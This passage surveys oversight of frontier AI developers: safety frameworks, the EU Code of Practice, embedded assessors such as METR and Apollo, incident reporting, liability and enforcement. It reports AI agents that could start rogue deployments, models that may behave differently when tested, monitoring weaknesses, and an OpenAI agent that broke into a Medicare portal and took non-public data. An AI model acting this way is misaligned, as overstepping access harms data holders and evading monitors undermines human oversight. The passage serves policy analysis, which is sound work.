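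Few people outside the companies know how to test such models well, and METR assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports open questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Outsiders can query a released model as any customer can, but only the developer can give them access to its unreleased models, training records and internal messages.

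### Safety frameworks and voluntary pledges

The least binding check is one the developer writes for itself. In a safety framework, a company describes which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them, and what protections it must have before it continues. For example, if tests show that a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, the company might have to secure the model against theft and block requests for that kind of help before releasing it. By February 2025, METR's list of companies with a published framework included Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

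The company sets the threshold, runs the test, judges the result and can rewrite the framework. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, recounts that Anthropic's framework provides for a risk report every three to six months, but that the company promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public review by outsiders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR later reviewed parts of the August report.

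*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the study that graded G42's division of roles, gave twelve companies' frameworks overall scores between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best practice from each of the twelve would have scored only 52%. The criteria came from older industries with dangerous products, so the low scores partly reflect how young the field is.

Seven AI companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more companies joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept these commitments. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. On the commitment to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

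Such scores measure what companies disclose better than what they do. A zero could mean that a company neglected security or that it kept its security measures private, which is sometimes prudent.

Disclosure appears to have declined. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly Stanford-led assessment of developers, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had added questions and companies, so the drop exaggerates any change in behaviour. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, one of the index's score sheets, records a zero for explaining how OpenAI acquires data, although the company had said it trained two models on public internet data, data from partners, and data from users and human trainers. A vendor of hiring tools could not tell from such a description whether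 the model had learned from old hiring decisions.

In the 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies also pledged to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). That wording lets each company choose its evaluator and decide how much to show it.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 is also voluntary, but the AI Act duties it is based on are mandatory. The Code has three chapters.

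The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The transparency chapter matters most to a company like the vendor of the CV-ranking tool. A developer that follows this chapter documents its model for businesses that build on the model, and answers their requests for further necessary information within 14 days.

The third chapter, on safety and security, applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models. Signatories promise to examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They set measurable limits in advance, so that they cannot relax them just before a release, and they divide responsibility within the company under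 Commitment 8. They also have independent external evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already found safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

The company still decides how much risk is acceptable. It reports its reasoning to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. It has to publish only a summary, and only if the public needs one to assess or reduce the risk.

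Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, and as of January 2026 no major Chinese developer had signed. A signatory may use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but this falls short of the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. Companies that have not signed have the same legal duties and must demonstrate compliance in some other way.

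The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, require access to the source code, and test a model or appoint independent experts to test it. It can order a developer to reduce a risk or take a model off the EU market. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

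These powers matter even if the Commission rarely uses them, because a developer cannot end an examination by withdrawing its consent. But the AI Office needs staff who can interpret the information it obtains, and it has to recruit them from the same small pool as the developers.

### State laws and the bills before Congress

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, legally requires some developers to publish their own framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators took part. These requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks and requires developers to report serious incidents.

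Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its published promises breaks the law, but it can lower those promises if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law penalises breaking promises more than setting low standards, so a cautious lawyer might advise a client to promise less.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended act closely resembles California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and report every year.

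| Law | Main duty of the largest developers | Outside check before release | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Independent evaluation for those who follow the Code, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | None | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it | None | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations |

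All three laws use computing power to decide which models deserve the closest attention. Regulators can count operations before anyone has tested a model, but this measure becomes less reliable as training becomes more efficient. A developer that learns to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power may drop below the threshold, even though the model is just as dangerous.

Members of the US Congress have made three larger proposals, none of which was law as of 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws.

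Proposed US laws differ in when the government would step in. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for harm their models cause third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, during which a developer could replace its models several times.

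### Assessors inside the companies

While legislators debated, two developers voluntarily agreed to give outsiders access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. Its six members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to leave out certain information.

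OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: Apollo Research and METR, which test whether AI systems behave as intended; Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory; and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the terms of the arrangements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* add details.

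| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic may redact non-public information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by reward | Versions of the model and records from that run | OpenAI may redact confidential information and request a delay |
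| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models and training records | OpenAI may request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks; a handful of models, at least one of them internal | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
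| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | The models' internals | Goodfire publishes some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR and Transluce accept no payment for this work, though the companies supply computing power. Anthropic also has a paid evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in the same announcement that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. It considers pooled or government funding better than its own payments, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

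OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. Even Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. Apollo may publish what it learns in such conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

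An employee may well not share her concerns with an assessor if she knows the company will hear about the conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects its relationships with them to deepen.

Some of the terms protect the public. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. Apollo may explain how redactions weaken a conclusion. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend, because the main argument for placing assessors inside a company is that risks arise in models the public never sees.

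### What the assessors have found

OpenAI's four assessments had hardly begun by early December 2026, so the published findings come mostly from METR's earlier work.

In February and March 2026, METR examined the internal use of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models and shared non-public information about how they monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to stop. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

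Two shorter exercises tested the systems that companies use to monitor their own agents. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic, and two people, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed weaknesses the companies had not known about. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting systems in use, but METR had not verified the fixes, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

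METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have been mixed. METR (2025) found the evidence in an early report clear and reasonably complete, and judged the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

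The review of the August report compared Anthropic's public and private statements. The company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold. An outsider who could only test the models would not have found the difference between the two versions.

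In its largest study, METR investigated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

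The public evidence is weaker than the headline. Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR also saw internal measures and forecasts, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

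That is a legitimate concern, since publishing the withheld evidence might worsen the race that worries METR. But readers have to take the central conclusion on trust, although they can see that there were redactions, and METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full information, which would let elected officials check the conclusion without giving the details to competitors.

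### Whether a company's guests can check it

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. An accountant with such ties might have to decline the audit. The comparison with bank supervisors also fails on authority, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

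METR's own reports support part of this. In the study of four companies, METR let any participant withdraw before approving the use of its information, and readers would never have learned of the withdrawal. METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations made it slower to dispute redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. During the later study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

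Defenders reply that an outsider without access would have found out much less. Apollo Research gives three reasons for working inside a company. Some of the most serious risks arise while the company uses a model internally. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every use and what staff do after an alarm. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, so an assessor needs records of how they behave at other times.

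The findings so far support the defenders' view of what access reveals, since an assessor without it could not have compared the two versions of the August report or tested the monitoring systems. The critics' concern about power also holds up, because METR could neither insist on the computing check nor publish its best evidence. METR did publish criticism of Anthropic more than once, which an assessor beholden to the company would probably have avoided, but nobody knows how METR would act if a finding threatened a major release.

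METR depends less on the companies it checks for money than most auditors do. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no fees from developers for this work. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. In Gujarat, auditors became more honest after the factories stopped both choosing and paying them. AI developers don't pay METR, but they still choose their auditor.

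### Proposals for stronger audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels for how much an audit can prove. They run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit that gives limited assurance, to AAL-4, continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. From AAL-2 upwards, auditors would spend months or longer at the company, with deep access to its systems, security and decision-making. They could interview staff to learn how procedures work in practice.

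Such a scale would make some announcements easier to interpret. A six-week review of selected tests and an eleven-week study with wide access to internal data are both "embedded" assessments, but they justify different degrees of confidence. Even with such a scale, a company can refuse access unless a law or a large customer demands it.

AEF-1, an existing but more modest standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, is a checklist with which evaluators document the independence, access and transparency they had. Transluce will use it for its report on OpenAI. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), AEF-1 covers access to models, data and documents, but does not require access to the development process or the people involved.

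Bodkin and colleagues propose also examining the developers' staff. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, so the people who approve a change may no longer understand it. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks an important piece of work, such as a change in how the company trains a model, and asks those responsible to explain its design and results without help from AI. If they can't, work that depends on it stops until they can, and repeated failures suspend the team's right to release anything. The proposal addresses the usual weakness of human oversight, which is that reviewers approve work they haven't understood. But the supporting evidence concerns declining review in open-source projects, and no trial has shown that these audits prevent harm.

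All these audits require someone with the power to make developers accept them. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Hadfield and Clark (2026) that governments license private regulators and require each developer to have one of them verify its compliance. A developer could then no longer refuse all outside checks, but it could still choose a lenient regulator unless the government made the choice, as the researchers did when they assigned auditors in Gujarat.

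## Reporting failures, compensating people harmed and enforcing the rules

Suppose the woman whom the CV-ranking tool placed 137th for a warehouse job deserved an interview, but didn't get one because she had spent four years caring for her father. Several people would have to act before anything improved for her or the next applicant, and each would need the means to do so.

| Step | What must exist | In her case |
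|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | A sign that software was involved, and a way to compare cases | She reads the notice on the application form and hears from other carers |
| Someone reports | A known address, a deadline and protection for insiders | She complains to the supervisory authority, or one of the vendor's engineers does |
| An authority investigates | Trained staff with access to the tool and its logs | An inspector submits pairs of CVs with and without a gap |
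| The company corrects the system | A power to order changes or withdraw the product | The vendor removes the penalty, and the employer rereads the CVs it affected |
| Someone compensates her | A legal claim she can prove and afford | The employer or the vendor pays |
| Others learn | A published account of the fault | Other customers of the vendor check their own rankings |

### Noticing a failure

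An American applicant found a fault by applying twice to the tutoring company iTutorGroup, which rejected the first application but offered an interview when the second gave a later date of birth. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to more than 200 applicants. A carer with a four-year gap in employment can hardly repeat this test, because she would have to invent work to fill the gap.

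Several governments publish registers of the AI systems they use, so that people can at least find out that software is involved. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,421 descriptions in April 2026, up from 1,034 the previous July. Judging how complete a register is also requires a count of the systems in use, which the Netherlands Court of Audit made in 2024, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. Seventy government organisations told the court about 433 AI systems they were using or had used, and 5% of these were in the register. Not all of them had to be registered, and 167 were experimental. Even if every registered system was among the other 266, only about 8% of those would be registered.

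The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) found in *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* (2025) that more than half of municipalities had registered no algorithms, and called for compulsory registration. In March 2026 it said that organisations often mislabel AI systems as mere algorithms, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026).

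Britain's register is much smaller. In late 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, admitted that the public sector had not taken transparency about algorithms seriously enough, according to Burges Salmon's *How is AI being used in UK government*. The government then promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record of every relevant tool that its departments had identified by March of that year. *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, a page at the OECD, states that the government kept the promise and had published 125 records. The promise did not cover public bodies attached to departments, or tools that departments had failed to identify. A later count in Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* found 136 records from 73 bodies.

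The larger American federal inventory listed more than 1,700 uses of AI at 37 agencies in December 2024. The agencies judged that 227 of these could affect people's rights or safety. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish their uses. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, checked earlier inventories and found that only five of 20 agencies had given complete information on every use.

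Publishing information helps little if people cannot find or understand it. Australian agencies have had to publish statements on their use of AI since February 2025, but many are hard to find or uninformative, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

None of these registers covers private employers. From December 2027, the vendor and any public bodies that use its tool will have to enter it in the EU's database, but a warehouse company will not. The applicant could look up the tool there but not find out which private employers use it to rank people.

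### The duty to report serious incidents

Under *Article 73* of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they occurred. These are faults that directly or indirectly lead to a death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the separate deadlines for developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

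| Incident | High-risk system | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Breach of fundamental rights, or other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

One wrong rejection is unlikely to count as a serious incident, but a tool that systematically ranks carers low may well count. Most carers are women, so penalising career gaps can amount to indirect sex discrimination. The vendor would have to report the incident as soon as it had established a reasonable likelihood that its tool was the cause, and within 15 days of when it or, where applicable, the employer became aware of the incident. If the fault harmed people in several EU countries, the limit could fall to two days. The vendor may send an incomplete report first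 and the rest later.

The vendor must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authority before changing the tool in a way that could obscure the cause. An engineer who quietly deletes the tool's penalty for employment gaps would help future applicants but destroy evidence that earlier applicants need. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also inform the European Commission and the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality commission. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of harmful patterns as one purpose of reporting. If forty employers each notice a few odd rejections, an authority that receives all their reports can recognise that one product is at fault.

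Sources disagree about when the reporting duty begins. The online text of Article 73 gives 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, and the 2026 amendment did not change that date for this article. But the amendment postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, and the duty covers no systems until those rules apply. Latvia's central bank accordingly states in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* that the duty begins with the other high-risk duties, which for recruitment tools means 2 December 2027. Older tools that are exempt from those duties are also exempt from this one.

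The duty to report incidents already applies to general-purpose models. OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office of its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in that case but may not require one in future cases.

### The Medicare portal breach

An incident in Australia shows where delays arise when nobody has a firm duty to report. In June 2026 OpenAI was using an internal AI agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text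 messages that a minister released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
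| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity bodies know | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach only in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, so only better monitoring could have shortened the first 54 days. A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of a breach would not have helped. OpenAI then took another 29 days to report it. Under a five-day limit like the EU's for cybersecurity breaches, it would have had to tell the Australian government by 17 August. The government was mostly responsible for the last nine days of delay. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, although the agency has a security centre that works around the clock.

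The damage appears to have been small. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the direct implications were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". But for almost three months, the agency did not know about the weakness and so could not fix it, and others could have used it during that time.

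In November the Australian government announced an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly or to allow independent checks of their models (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)). It also accepted a recommendation to consider a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. Prosecutors would then not have to prove that somebody at the company intended what an agent did. The government plans to legislate in 2027. The professional body for Australia's technology workers asked where people able to investigate such incidents would come from. The New York agency responsible for the bias-audit law never solved that problem.

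### Protecting the people who know

A company's staff usually learn of a fault long before any authority does. Under the EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019, an employer may not dismiss, demote or otherwise punish someone who reports a breach of the laws it covers. If a dismissed employee goes to court, the employer has to prove that the report was not the reason. Whoever receives the report must acknowledge it within seven days and, as a rule, respond within three months. The directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office has run an encrypted channel for anonymous reports since November 2025.

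This protection would still have gaps for an engineer at the vendor. The vendor has 40 workers, and companies with fewer than 50 generally don't need an internal reporting channel, so she may have to go straight to an authority, which the directive allows. The directive covers data protection but not employment discrimination. So until the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, she would be safest reporting that the tool ranks carers low if her report also concerned a breach of the GDPR, unless her country's law goes further than the directive.

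Companies can also use financial pressure to discourage former employees from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that meant they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the terms after the news site *Vox* reported on them. California's law on frontier developers, which includes protections for whistleblowers, came later.

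### Orders, fines and withdrawal

A national authority will be able to order the vendor to correct its tool, withdraw it from sale or recall it. The AI Act's highest fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for most breaches of the high-risk duties, and €35 million or 7% for banned practices. The higher amount applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. If the vendor has 300 customers who each pay €8,000 a year, its turnover is €2.4 million and the highest fine for neglecting its high-risk duties is €72,000. An order to withdraw the tool would cost it far more than the fine, because it would lose the whole €2.4 million.

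If one company makes both a general-purpose model and a hiring tool built on it, the European Union's AI Office supervises the tool. An amendment the EU adopted in 2026 lets the office enter premises, copy records and question staff. The office can also impose penalty payments of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day the company defies it. It must publish its decisions with the company's name and the penalty, which lets other vendors learn from the case.

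So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. In November 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In an open letter, three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also called for the capacity to verify what developers report about themselves. Without it, the Commission can more easily punish companies that disclose their incidents than companies that underreport them.

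### Who pays the rejected applicant

Fines go to the state, so people harmed by an AI system need a separate claim to get compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, including AI. If a faulty update made a warehouse robot injure a worker, she could claim from the manufacturer without proving that anyone had been careless. A court could order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and, if it refused, presume that the robot was defective. But the directive compensates only for death, injury, damaged property and lost private data. According to its preamble, discrimination alone does not trigger liability.

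In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for such cases, the AI Liability Directive. It would have given people suing over someone's fault access to evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, a presumption that the fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission gave the example of a person who suffers discrimination in a recruitment process that uses AI. Member states and industry were unenthusiastic, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

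The applicant therefore has to rely on older law. Under EU rules on equal treatment, if she can show facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. Those facts can be hard to get. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, though a court may count it against the employer if it refuses to tell her anything. An audit showing that the tool marks down career gaps would therefore help her case a great deal. She can also claim damages under the GDPR if the employer processed her data unlawfully.

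Compensation is modest. In Germany, a job applicant who faced discrimination but would not have been hired anyway can receive at most three months' pay for the unequal treatment itself. Suppose 40 carers a year each have a claim worth €7,500, or €300,000 in all, but only two find out and sue. If the employer pays them €15,000 in total and repairing the system would cost €30,000, an employer that considers only the money will leave the system as it is. Private claims deter employers in proportion to how many victims discover what happened, and few victims of discriminatory hiring software do.

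American law makes it easier to sue as a group. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. He says that more than 100 employers using its software rejected him. In 2024 a federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Workday denies discrimination. If the theory succeeds, vendors of hiring software in the United States can be held liable as well as their customers.

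States can also sue without waiting for a victim. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). They allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI answers that it has built age-specific protections and wants to work with the states. Nobody has yet proved the allegations in court, but the suits show that governments can act before passing a law on AI.

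### What insurers could do, and why some decline

Insurance can turn the risk of a future liability claim into a yearly premium. If an untested tool has a 2% chance a year of causing a €500,000 claim, an insurer must charge at least €10,000 a year to cover it. If proper testing halves that chance, the insurer can lower the premium by €5,000, which gives the vendor a reason to test even without inspections. American steam boiler insurers worked this way in the nineteenth century and employed their own inspectors. But Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers improve safety less often than enthusiasts assume, partly because careful monitoring is expensive and competitors can benefit from it.

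The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that the insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from certain policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Insurers have little past data for estimating such losses and find it hard to tell why a model fails.

Insurers also worry that many customers will suffer the same loss at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 employers, each with a 1% chance a year of a €100,000 claim. If the faults are unrelated, it can expect about ten claims a year and will almost never see more than twenty, so €2 million is enough for nearly any year. If all 1,000 use the same hiring tool, the average is still ten claims a year, but there may be none for 99 years and then 1,000 at once, costing €100 million. The insurer could limit how many users of one model it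 covers, or governments could bear extreme losses, as several do for nuclear accidents and terrorism. Some specialist insurers sell cover for AI errors, but a vendor should check whether its general policy still covers them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands had nearly every safeguard, but for years none of them worked for parents who received childcare benefits. The tax authority paid the benefits in advance and checked later. Over more than a decade, it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudulent or grossly negligent. Officials often reclaimed a whole year's benefits, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013, a self-learning model helped choose which applications staff should examine, and it treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. According to Amnesty International's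 *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials who received high-risk cases were given no information about why the model had selected them.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly in one large group of cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors set the advice aside, and the memo became public only in 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman also recommended compensation, for about 230 families, but the recommendation was not binding. Parents who went to court lost, because the highest administrative court held until October 2019 that the law required full repayment. The data protection authority published its finding of discrimination in July 2020 and imposed a fine of €2.75 million at the end of 2021, paid by one state body to another.

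People outside these procedures exposed the scandal. The lawyer Eva González Pérez noticed that many of her clients had the same problem and kept demanding their files. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, repeatedly questioned ministers, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws published what the authority had withheld. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

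The courts could intervene, but they saw one family at a time and missed the pattern. The people who saw it lacked the power to act, and the memo went to the managers it criticised. Much of the damage came from the rule on full repayment and from officials who presumed guilt, so a better model would not have prevented the scandal. But a public register entry that listed nationality as an input might have prompted questions years earlier. For the CV-ranking tool, one person should see all the complaints, and internal warnings should reach the supervisory board or an authority as well as the head of product.

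### Whether enforcement changes conduct

Evidence from AI consists mostly of single cases. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later with more information for users, a way to object to the use of their data for training, and a question about age. The order clearly caused these changes, but they required little of OpenAI, and asking users their age stops few children from using the service.

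Workplace safety offers stronger evidence because California chose some of its inspections at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson found that inspected workplaces had a 9.4% drop in injury rates and a 26% drop in injury costs compared with similar uninspected ones. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson found that after the US safety agency issued press releases about serious violations, nearby workplaces in the same industry committed far fewer violations. He estimated that the agency would need about 210 inspections to achieve the same effect as one press release. Inspections of hiring software may achieve less because unfair rankings are harder to see than injuries, but the press-release finding is a good argument for naming violators in published decisions.

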